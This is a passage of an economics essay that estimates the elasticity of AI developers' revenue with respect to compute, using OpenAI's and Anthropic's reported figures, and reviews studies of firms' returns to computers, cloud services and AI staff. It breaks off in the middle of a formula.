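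The two results differ because the price of an operation and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Operations became much cheaper, and firms bought far more of them per researcher, as they would if compute could replace people. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to researchers' rising pay. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them. If small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models, the baseline is closer to the truth.

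Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. They had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they say the alternative estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests that even the definition of training compute is unsettled. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. Firms choose their compute and hiring together, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

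The paper describes its checks as giving similar results, but the baseline estimate varies more than that suggests. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently, which would make compute and researchers mild complements. The alternative estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but this consistency is weak evidence given the assumption about research compute. The data therefore do not settle whether compute can replace researchers.

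Nearly all of these observations come from years when people did the research. Developers can now also spend compute on running AI models that do some of the researchers' work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates from compute for experiments. In its model, research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Extra compute speeds up the automated tasks, but the human tasks increasingly limit total research output unless AI models become capable enough to take them over. Even then, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, a shortage of compute for experiments could become the bottleneck, because automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas.

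## What the accounts of AI developers show

The most useful public figures on compute and revenue come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave three pairs of numbers in a post on its website. Anthropic had to disclose much more in its S-1, the prospectus a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. It made the S-1 public on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

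### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

Friar measured compute by the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualized revenue, which is the current pace of sales multiplied up to a full year, grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. The compute elasticity of revenue over the two years is therefore

e = ln(20/2) / ln(1.9/0.2) = 2.30 / 2.25 ≈ 1.02

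On these figures, revenue grew in proportion to compute over a nearly tenfold range, so returns did not diminish. But OpenAI was replacing its chips with more efficient ones, so the number of operations per second it could perform grew faster than its capacity in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the gigawatts into an equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, based on the chips' peak operations per second.

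| Year | Capacity (GW) | H100 equivalents | Annualized revenue | Added revenue per added GW | Added revenue per added H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | $2 billion | | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10.0 billion | $13,300 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | $20 billion | $10.8 billion | $10,800 |

Per operation, e is ln 10 / ln 17, or 0.81. Over the same three years, returns were roughly constant per gigawatt but diminishing per operation, and a test of diminishing returns has to measure compute in operations. OpenAI's annualized revenue would have had to reach $34 billion in 2025, rather than $20 billion, to grow as fast as the number of operations its chips could perform. The conversion from gigawatts to operations is uncertain because Epoch AI had to assume which chips OpenAI was using, but the roughly $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud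 compute in 2025 implies a similar total.

Even 0.81 probably overstates the return to compute, because better algorithms also improved the models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they raised revenue, but if they raised it by 39 per cent a year at any given amount of compute, as in the earlier worked example, the underlying elasticity would be 0.58.

Three data points from one company would be weak evidence even without other problems. Compute capacity and revenue both roughly tripled each year, so the data show little more than the ratio of their growth rates. Anything else at OpenAI that tripled each year would have fitted revenue just as well. The result is also sensitive to rounding. If the true capacity in 2023 was 0.15 gigawatts, the elasticity of revenue with respect to capacity would fall to 0.91, and if it was 0.25, the elasticity would rise to 1.14. OpenAI also chose which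 measure and which years to report.

Figures for 2026 could be a better test, because OpenAI published its claim before the year's results were known. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of the year. It also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute, three times as much as in 2025. If revenue were proportional to gigawatts, it would then reach an annualized $53 billion to $63 billion. OpenAI filed for its own share sale confidentially and has postponed it to 2027, so it has not had to publish accounts like Anthropic's.

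### Anthropic's seven quarters

Anthropic's prospectus covers seven quarters. The revenue figures below come from the filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which quotes it directly, Sacra's *Anthropic*, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Sacra also gives compute expense for the latest quarter. The compute figures for earlier quarters are approximate. They were calculated by subtraction and division from totals for longer periods and from ratios reported by Tom's Hardware and by Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

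| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute expense ($ billion) | Revenue per compute dollar | Added revenue per added compute dollar | Elasticity since previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.376 | 0.94 | 0.40 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.787 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.382 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.040 | 2.96 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 3.39 | 1.40 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
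| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 1.3 | 0.67 |

Anthropic's results look best when compared with the year before. The Tribune (2026) reported that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 1,127 per cent and compute expense up 382 per cent, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute expense is ln 12.27 / ln 4.82, or about 1.6. It is also about 1.6 over the whole table, in which compute expense rises tenfold and revenue 45-fold. If nothing else had changed, this would show strongly increasing returns.

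The quarterly figures don't show a stable relationship between compute and revenue, because the elasticity jumps from 1.1 to 6.2 and then falls to 0.67 within three quarters. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 per cent more on compute than in the quarter before, but its revenue more than doubled, so some other change must account for most of the revenue growth.

According to Tom's Hardware's report on the filing, Anthropic had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and this compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". On this account, revenue per compute dollar rose fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026 mostly because demand surged while the amount of compute was largely settled, although earlier compute may have helped to produce the models customers wanted.

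Anthropic could have doubled its sales with almost no additional compute by moving chips from research to serving customers, using idle chips during quiet hours, using less computation per request or earning more per request. The accounts don't show how much each of these contributed, but the split of spending shows how much the result depends on which spending revenue is divided by. Revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

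| Compute measure | First half of 2025 ($ billion) | First half of 2026 ($ billion) | Elasticity of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 3.1 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 1.7 |
| All compute | 2.33 | 8.95 | 2.0 |

Adding chips that serve customers would have a return of at most 1 unless prices rose, so the rest of the 3.1 must come from models that are better or cheaper to run, fuller use of the chips, and greater demand. The research figure is also hard to interpret, because much of the research spending in early 2026 went on models that Anthropic had not yet released.

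### The third quarter of 2026

Between the second and third quarters, compute expense rose 78 per cent and revenue only 47 per cent. The elasticity was

e = ln(16.956/11.555) / ln(9.86/5.56) ≈ 0.67

This is the only quarter in the table in which revenue grew more slowly than compute expense. It might be the first sign of diminishing returns at Anthropic, but three other things changed in the same quarter.

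The most important factor was the price of compute. The filing, as quoted by Rijo, attributes the quarter's operating loss primarily to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme. According to the filing, the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Half of the quarter's compute bill was therefore at the higher price. The size of the premium matters a great deal, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify it.

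Suppose short-term compute costs p times as much per unit as compute under long contracts, and Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter. The third quarter's compute is then worth 4.86 + 5.0/p billion dollars at long-contract prices.

Revenue also needs a correction for price cuts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding this back gives revenue at constant prices. The table makes both corrections.

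| Premium on short-term compute | Growth in compute at constant prices | Elasticity, reported revenue | Elasticity, revenue at constant prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 48% | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 33% | 1.36 | 1.48 |

If the premium was about 40 per cent, revenue at constant prices would have risen by the same proportion as the quantity of compute. A premium of that size is plausible in a year when the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Some of the short-term compute may already have been available in the second quarter, in which case these corrections are too large. The price cuts alone explain very little of the drop.

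Anthropic may also have paid unusually little for compute in the second quarter. Analytics Drift (2026), a newsletter, says that a filing by SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, shows Anthropic paying a reduced rate in May and June for capacity with a full price of $1.25 billion a month. Galaxus' *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) presumes that the end of this discount raised third-quarter costs. If the reduced rate was half the full rate, counting both months at the full rate would bring the elasticity to 1.03 with no other correction. But Anthropic was still moving onto the site during those months, so it may have paid less because fewer chips were ready, in which case there was no discount to correct for.

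The fall to 0.67 is therefore weak evidence that an added chip had become less productive, and better evidence that an added dollar spent on compute had. A firm that can wait 12 to 18 months orders compute at long-contract prices, while one that wants to grow faster has to outbid other buyers for what is available now. This is a common form of diminishing returns in business, in which the extra input works as well as before but costs more. Economists estimating a production function would separate the higher price from any fall in productivity, but both affect whether a firm can keep growing by buying compute.

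Anthropic thinks the premium is temporary. Nolan describes the company's plan to replace short-term compute with cheaper dedicated capacity, called Anthropic Direct, as that capacity becomes available. The Tribune reports that the company expects to use more short-term compute in the near term.

Weaker demand may also explain the slower growth, since a firm can lose revenue to rivals however many chips it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', or possibly to seasonal weakness, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Sacra notes that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. It also cites the legal software firm Spellbook, which moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

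This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic always had more demand than compute. If demand exceeded compute throughout the quarter, losing some customers to OpenAI should have reduced unmet demand without slowing sales. Both can be true if shortages affected only some products or some hours of the day, or if most of the new compute went to research. I don't think we can tell from the published figures which of these happened.

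The added compute roughly paid for itself within the quarter. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue, or about $1.01 after partner fees and marketing, if those took the same share of revenue as in the first half of the year (about 19 cents per dollar). Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), wants Anthropic to prove that every added dollar of compute generates more value than the one before. That would require increasing returns, which is a much stricter condition than profitability. A firm with diminishing returns can profitably keep buying compute until the last dollar only just pays for itself.

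According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic amended the filing again on 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The accounts in the prospectus still end on 30 September. The next test will be whether revenue keeps pace with the commitments in the November amendment. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the year to September 2027, compared with compute expense of about $22 billion the year before. To earn $1.72 per committed dollar, Anthropic would need revenue of about $122 billion, up from $35 billion in the year to September 2026. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion by the end of October.

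### Whether the compute brought the revenue

Both companies claim that a shortage of compute held back their sales. They have an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's purchases support the claim. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI points out that this is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Anthropic then paid a premium for short-term capacity. A company usually pays a premium only if it expects the extra compute to be worth more than the price, although it may expect the benefit to come from research rather than near-term sales.

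If the shortage was real, more compute would have brought in some more revenue, but not necessarily proportionally more, and compute may not explain most of the growth.

Growth also pays for compute. Anthropic's orders for future compute grew with, and largely after, a jump in its revenue. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June, and Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion of further minimums signed since, including leases. Investors also responded to the growth, valuing the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion in a single round.

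By contrast, Anthropic had ordered much of the compute that served customers in early 2026 a year or more before. But it may simply have forecast its own demand correctly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the risk that demand falls short of the capacity the firm has promised to pay for. According to Hindustan Times, he said in a podcast that if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". He would have little reason to worry about this if compute reliably brought in the revenue to pay for it.

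Inputs other than compute also grew. Financial Express (2026) reports that Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, while its trailing twelve-month revenue rose by about 1,200 per cent. The elasticity of revenue with respect to staff is ln 13 / ln 2.7, or about 2.6, well above the 1.6 for compute. Few people would conclude that doubling its staff alone would multiply Anthropic's revenue by six. The compute elasticity is calculated in the same way, so it should be interpreted with the same caution.

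Anthropic's sales channels also expanded. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Hindustan Times puts the increase in fees to partners at $2.7 billion, more than a sixth of the increase in revenue over the same period. The marketplaces keep this money, so revenue somewhat overstates what Anthropic gained.

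The yearly comparison also counts improvements in the models as a return to compute. Suppose the true elasticity was 0.7. To produce a measured 1.6 in the third quarter, revenue at a given amount of compute must have risen by a factor of

exp[(1.6 − 0.7) × ln 4.82] ≈ 4.1

A fourfold shift in one year is large, but Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving cost rose sixfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Existing business customers were also spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, by the measure in the filing that excludes fixed-price consumer plans. Anthropic's results could reflect either ordinary diminishing returns combined with better products and fast-growing demand, or constant returns with a smaller shift.

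Where Anthropic's own compute produced the better models, the gain came from spending in earlier quarters. But the accounts match each quarter's revenue with the same quarter's expense, which includes training for later models. That can bias the elasticity in either direction, because compute looks less productive than it is in a quarter of heavy training and more productive than it is in the quarter when customers adopt the resulting model.

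### Other firms with large amounts of compute

Compute alone does not seem to be enough to produce revenue, since the firms with the most chips are not the ones that sell the most AI. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google had about 4 million H100 equivalents in operation and Meta owned about 2.3 million, some of which it may not yet have installed. It estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were the two leaders in language models, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as still spending heavily to catch up.

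The comparison is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. Google rents about half of its machine-learning compute to cloud customers or uses it to serve them, and spends part of the rest on systems that recommend content. In mid-2025, Meta used perhaps half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those chips earn money through advertising, so Meta may have a good return on compute that doesn't appear in AI sales. The laboratories inside both companies had much less compute than the company totals, and Epoch AI is unsure whether Google's had more than OpenAI.

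xAI is a cleaner case, since it was mainly an AI developer and had perhaps two-thirds as much compute as Anthropic. In 2026 it let Anthropic have Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, for a fee. The agreement later grew to as much as $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. The same chips were evidently worth more to Anthropic than to the company that had built the data centre to develop its own models. Anthropic had customers waiting and xAI presumably had fewer, or had less use for those particular chips. Either way, the return to a unit of compute depended heavily on who was using it.

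The deal also shows that a firm can earn revenue from compute without a successful model. In a shortage, any owner of suitable chips can rent them out, and xAI's parent did so profitably enough to give up a whole site. That rental income would rise in proportion to the number of chips, at least until the owner had enough to push the market price down. But the income depends on chips being scarce, so it would shrink as other firms built more data centres.

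At the end of 2025, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $11,800 per H100 equivalent, and Anthropic had at most about $9,000. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $45 billion, five times its level at the end of 2025, while its quarterly compute expense less than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The gap in compute between the two firms was much more stable than the gap in revenue, which again suggests that products and demand accounted for much of the change in revenue.

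The large cloud companies provide a different kind of test, because they buy chips mainly to rent them out or to run their own services. Epoch AI estimates that their capital spending was growing at about 70 per cent a year in 2025, with similar growth planned for 2026. This spending now takes up most of their operating profits, so it must have grown faster than profits did. Profits would be expected to lag early in a building boom even if returns were constant, because a company pays for a data centre before it opens and earns from it for years afterwards. Total revenue is also a poor guide to returns, because these companies sell advertising, software and much else besides AI.

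Even cloud companies' AI revenue is hard to interpret, because some of it comes from AI developers they have funded. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic pays both companies for compute. When Anthropic spends Google's investment on Google's chips, Google's capital spending and cloud revenue both rise before any outside customer has paid to use Claude. A comparison of compute with revenue across the industry would therefore have to count only what final customers spend.

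## What happened to ordinary firms that bought computers, cloud services and AI

Most firms that buy computing power use it to run some other business, such as banking or making car parts. Economists have studied thousands of these firms since the late 1980s, including some that bought computers and barely grew. But most of the data come from before generative AI, and few studies measured how much compute a firm used. Most recorded the value of a firm's computers, whether it bought any cloud services, or how many AI specialists it employed.

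### Computers and reorganization

Early research on computers in business often found little benefit. *Computers and Economic Growth* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994) cites one estimate from that period that an extra dollar of information technology (IT) added only 80 cents of value.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt used newer data from an annual survey of 367 large American firms between 1988 and 1992. They valued each firm's mainframes and personal computers and corrected for the falling price of computing power, so their measure is closer to a quantity of compute than to money spent. They estimated how value added (sales minus purchased materials) varied with a firm's computers, other capital, IT staff and other labour.

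For manufacturers, the elasticity of value added with respect to computers was 0.034, with a standard error of 0.009. Doubling a firm's computers and nothing else would raise its value added by about 2.4 per cent. The elasticity for other capital was 0.219. But computers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the firms' capital, so an extra dollar's worth of computers went with nearly ten times as much added output as an extra dollar's worth of other capital. Computers also cost more to own, mainly because they lose value quickly, but only about four times as much. Economists call this gap between added output and the cost of ownership an excess return.

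A firm can earn an excess return on computers even when returns diminish steeply. If the elasticity stays at 0.034, a firm with ten times as many computers gains about 89 per cent less output from adding another. The excess return would disappear once the firm owned roughly two and a half times as many computers as before, if the cost of owning each one stayed the same. The standard formula assumes that the elasticity is the same at every scale, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt also tried a more flexible formula and got similar, though less precise, estimates. The elasticities of all the inputs added up to about 1, so returns to scale were nearly constant.

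According to the study, computers still contributed about one percentage point a year to the firms' output growth, more than all their other capital combined. With an elasticity of 0.034, the stock of computers must have grown by about 30 per cent a year to contribute that much. As in Thompson and colleagues' chess data, fast growth in computing made up for a tiny exponent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt don't claim to have shown that computers caused the extra output. Managers of successful firms may just like spending money on technology. To check this, they compared each firm only with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in the quality of management. The elasticity for computers fell only slightly, from 0.033 to 0.029, but the elasticity for IT staff fell to about 30 per cent of its original value, so much of the apparent return on IT staff may have come from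 differences between firms. The check doesn't rule out the possibility that firms buy computers because they are having a good year.

*Computing Productivity* (2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. The gains from computers were about what a normal investment would earn when measured over one year, and up to five times greater when measured over five to seven years.

If computers produced value on their own, that value should not take seven years to appear. Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that firms were also making large, slow investments, possibly missing from the data, in things that make computers useful, such as new procedures and ways of organizing work. Their review *Beyond Computation*, which draws on case studies as well as statistics, also concludes that these organizational investments strongly influence how much IT is worth to a firm.

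Suppose a firm spends $1 million on computers and, over several years, $4 million of staff time on retraining and redesigning its work. The whole $5 million earns an ordinary 10 per cent a year, or $500,000. If the firm records the staff time as a running cost, the computers alone seem to earn 50 per cent. The next $1 million of computers won't earn 50 per cent unless the firm reorganizes again. Measuring over a longer period allows time for the investment to pay off, but other inputs can also change in that time, which makes it harder to isolate what the computers contributed.

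The American studies do not settle whether the return to computing varies with firm size. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard addressed this question in their work on IT and returns to scale in France, and found that larger firms invest a higher share of their sales in IT, according to *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2026).

The share of sales that a firm spends on IT is informative because it reflects the firm's own view of the return. A firm that keeps buying IT until the last euro only just pays for itself has

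e = (spending on IT) / (sales)

where e is the elasticity of its revenue with respect to IT. If large firms choose their spending this way, a higher share means a higher elasticity. IT would then matter more to production as a firm grows, which is one possible source of increasing returns to scale. But an elasticity that rises from 0.03 to 0.05, say, is still far below 1. A firm with a constant elasticity of 1 would have no point at which to stop, because if the first unit of compute paid for itself, so would every later one.

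### Renting computing instead of owning it

Before cloud services, a firm that wanted its own computing had to buy servers and employ people to run them, even if it needed very little. The cloud turned much of that fixed cost into a bill that depends on use. This ought to help firms that are small, or too new to know how much computing they will need.

DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis found that using the cloud raised the growth of young firms, which they attributed to lower IT investment per employee. Jin and McElheran found that young firms also gained the most from outsourcing IT. They suggest that renting spares a firm an expensive, irreversible investment before it knows whether it will succeed. Caldarola and Fontanelli, who summarise both papers, note that Jin and McElheran could not separate the cloud from other IT services.

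Caldarola and Fontanelli studied how the link between cloud services and sales growth varied with firm size. They combined government surveys of French firms in 2016 and 2018 with the firms' accounts, which gave them 16,216 observations of firms with at least ten employees. They compared five years of sales growth at firms that did and did not pay for cloud services, allowing for differences in age, capital, technical staff, managers' pay, industry and region. Sales at cloud users grew about 10 per cent more. The difference was 15.1 per cent for a firm at the 10th percentile of sales, 11.7 per cent at the median and 5.9 per cent at the 90th percentile.

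They offer two explanations for the decline: returns to digital investment may diminish, or large firms may have fewer customers left to win. They add that earlier research on IT and AI gives little support to the first. They cannot test it directly with their own data, because the survey asked whether a firm bought cloud services and not how many. A large firm that rents one accounting program is therefore counted the same way as a small firm that runs everything in the cloud. The percentages also don't show how much money is involved. The slope they estimate implies that the firm at the 90th percentile sells more than a hundred times as much as the one at the 10th, so its 5.9 per cent is a far larger sum.

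Caldarola and Fontanelli distinguished rented software, such as accounting or office programs, from rented infrastructure, meaning storage and computing power. Users of either type grew faster, by about 5 per cent for software and 7 per cent for infrastructure, but only the gain from software was smaller for larger firms. If ordinary diminishing returns to computing explained this, the gain from infrastructure should have shrunk with firm size too. A likelier reason is that cheap rented software gave small firms tools that large firms already had.

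The advantage for small firms appeared only among those that already used another digital technology, such as selling online or analyzing large data sets. Brynjolfsson and Hitt similarly found that the benefit of computers depended on the firm's other investments.

The result for infrastructure is the most relevant to the question of compute, but still not very relevant. About nine in ten cloud users rented infrastructure, nearly all of them for storage. Only 23 per cent of cloud users bought computing power in 2016, and 27 per cent in 2018. The researchers say their results held when they separated computing from storage.

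It is also hard to tell how much of the growth the cloud caused, because the surveys recorded cloud use at the end of the five years, and a firm may have grown before it bought the service. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured growth only after the 2016 survey, up to 2019. They also used lightning as an instrument, meaning something that affects cloud use but should not otherwise affect growth. Lightning makes broadband less reliable and more expensive to maintain, and firms in places with more lightning were less likely to use the cloud.

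This method again showed larger gains for small firms, but its estimates were about five times as large as those from the simple comparison. The estimates may reflect firms for which good broadband was especially important, or lightning may affect growth in some other way. Caldarola and Fontanelli advise caution about the size of these estimates.

*Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) uses detailed records of the computing that firms rented, which the French surveys lacked. The records cover nearly 100,000 firms and more than a billion virtual machines, which are rented shares of a provider's servers. The researchers measured how much of its rented capacity each firm needed for its work. A firm scored badly if it paid for machines it never used, or for large machines when smaller ones would have handled its busiest moments.

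New cloud users were 32.6 per cent more productive after one year and 44 per cent more productive after four, when they stopped improving. Differences between firms were much larger. A firm at the 90th percentile was 3.5 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so two firms with the same cloud bill can get very different amounts of computing done. A later version of the paper reports that substantial differences remained after ten years.

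These figures measure how well firms use rented machines. The researchers had no data on the firms' sales or other inputs, so a 33 per cent gain in this measure doesn't mean 33 per cent more output. But such a gain does show that learning can distort an estimate of the return to compute. Suppose a firm's revenue depends on the computing it gets done, with an elasticity of 0.7, and that it doubles its rented machines every year.

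| Period | Growth in machines | Growth in computing done | Measured elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 times | 2.65 times | 0.98 |
| Next three years | 8 times | 8.7 times | 0.73 |
| After that, each year | 2 times | 2 times | 0.70 |

This firm's returns seem almost constant in its first year and then seem to diminish, although the true elasticity is 0.7 throughout. A test for diminishing returns among new buyers of compute would have to allow for several years of learning.

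Expansion can also slow a firm's learning. Individual divisions kept improving after the fourth year, but the firm's average levelled off because the firm kept moving new divisions to the cloud, and each started out inefficient. The later version reports that divisions learned little from one another. A firm that adds compute by spreading it to new parts of the business may therefore get less from it for a while, even though the machines are just as good.

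### AI before chatbots

The most detailed study of AI in ordinary firms, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), measures AI by specialist staff rather than chips. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues searched résumés and job advertisements for skills such as machine learning. They then related the growth of 1,052 listed American firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018 to the change in the share of AI specialists on their staff.

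A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 19.5 per cent more sales over the eight years, or about 2 per cent a year, and with 18.1 per cent more employment. Sales began to increase two to three years after a firm hired the specialists, and firms that hired more of them had not been growing faster beforehand.

To test whether the AI investment caused the growth, the researchers used firms' recruiting links to universities as an instrument. Some universities had strong AI research before 2010, when few ordinary firms wanted it. Firms that already recruited from those universities later found it easier to hire AI graduates, and before 2010 they had not grown faster than other firms. With a full set of controls, this method gave an estimated effect on sales of 32 per cent. The estimate is too imprecise to be statistically distinguishable from the 19.5 per cent in the simple comparison,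 but it supports a causal effect. The main worry is that graduates of these universities may help a firm in other ways, so the researchers also controlled for each firm's links to universities that were strong in computer science generally or ranked in the top ten.

Sales grew, but operating expenses rose almost as much, by about 19 per cent, and neither sales per worker nor a broader measure of productivity changed noticeably. AI seems to have helped these firms expand into new products. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of AI workers went with about 13 per cent more trademarks and about 24 per cent more product patents. The firms needed more of their other inputs to make and sell the new products, so Babina and colleagues warn against reading their result as the return on an investment in AI.

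*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates the effect of AI staff on sales while holding capital, materials and other staff fixed. The elasticity of sales with respect to the number of AI staff is between 0.012 and 0.014, so doubling them would raise sales by about 1 per cent. The two studies measure AI staff differently, so their results can't be compared exactly, but one would expect this contrast if most of the growth in the first study also needed other inputs.

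In Babina and colleagues' sample, the quarter of firms that invested most in AI grew 31 per cent more than the others, and the top tenth grew 54 per cent more. The gains therefore seem to have continued among the heaviest investors. But AI investment was very uneven, so the top tenth may have invested many times as much as the rest of the top quarter. If so, the gain per AI specialist could still have fallen.

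*Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) models firms that use compute to extract knowledge from raw data. In this model, compute is of little use to a firm with little data, and more data makes a firm worse off if it has too little compute to process it. Better compute should therefore help firms with a lot of data the most.

They tested this on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events that changed what firms could do with compute. Amazon Web Services opened in 2006 and made computing easier to rent, and in 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The results supported the prediction in both cases. Another version of the paper, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?*, reports that access to data already processed by others narrowed the gap between firms with and without advanced AI.

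Extra data can therefore hide diminishing returns to compute, as extra workers did for machines in the chair workshop. A firm whose data grow as fast as its compute may seem to have constant returns, but only while it can find more equally useful data.

Studies of AI in firms can also disagree because they measure different things, as *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* emphasises. A firm may invent AI, build its own systems or buy them. For example, *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (David, de Souza and Schommer, 2026) uses 30 years of patents and finds that AI patents are associated with significant stock market responses. Patents identify inventors and share prices reflect investors' expectations, but neither measures how much compute a firm used or how much it earned from the last unit.

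### Why size seems to work in opposite directions

The cloud helped small French firms most, while AI specialists helped large American firms most. The table shows the extra sales growth associated with each technology.

| | Cloud services in France | AI specialists in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 15.1% (10th percentile of sales) | about 0 (smallest third) |
| Middle | 11.7% (median) | 18.3% (middle third) |
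| Large firms | 5.9% (90th percentile) | 20.4% (largest third) |
| Period of growth | five years to 2016 or 2018 | 2010 to 2018 |
| What the study compares | firms that pay for any cloud service except email with those that don't | a one standard deviation rise in the share of AI workers |

In the American data, the smallest third of firms differs from the rest, but the middle and largest thirds are very close, which gives little support to the idea that returns to AI keep rising with firm size. "Small" also means different things in the two columns. The French surveys cover firms with ten or more employees, whereas the American firms are all listed on a stock market, and many in the smallest third may be larger than the median French firm.

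Fixed costs can explain both patterns without any change in the return to computing. Suppose a system costs €200,000 a year to build and run in-house and, before that cost, raises a firm's annual profits by 5 per cent of its sales. A firm with sales of €2 million would gain €100,000, which is less than the system costs, so it would not build one. A firm with sales of €20 million would gain €1 million and would build the system.

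Then a cloud provider offers the same system for 1 per cent of sales. The small firm rents it and is €80,000 a year better off. The large firm would pay €200,000, which is what it pays already, so it gains nothing by switching. Although the system is worth 5 per cent of sales to both firms, only the large firm benefits from it until firms can rent it instead of building it.

In the 2010s, firms mostly had to build AI themselves, which took scarce specialists and large amounts of their own data, while rented software came ready to use. This explanation also fits the French result that only software favoured small firms, because rented servers are of limited use to a firm without its own programs and staff.

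Differences in demand may have contributed. A large firm that already serves most of its market gains little from software that helps it sell more of the same product. The American firms used AI to develop new products, which could bring in new customers. A firm's preparation may also matter more than its size. The small French firms needed other digital tools before they gained an advantage, and Babina and colleagues think that large firms did better with AI because they had more data. The two studies cover different countries, firms and technologies, so they cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

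If fixed costs are the main reason, generative AI should help small firms more than the AI of the 2010s did, because firms can rent it by subscription or per request. These studies cannot test this prediction. Caldarola and Fontanelli note that their data predate generative AI, and Babina and colleagues' measure of AI investment stops in 2018. Merali's experiments used recent language models but measured how quickly and how well individuals worked, not whether their employers grew.

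### What customers' returns mean for AI developers

The returns that ordinary firms get from compute also limit what they will pay an AI developer for it. Suppose that customers produce

Y = B C^a

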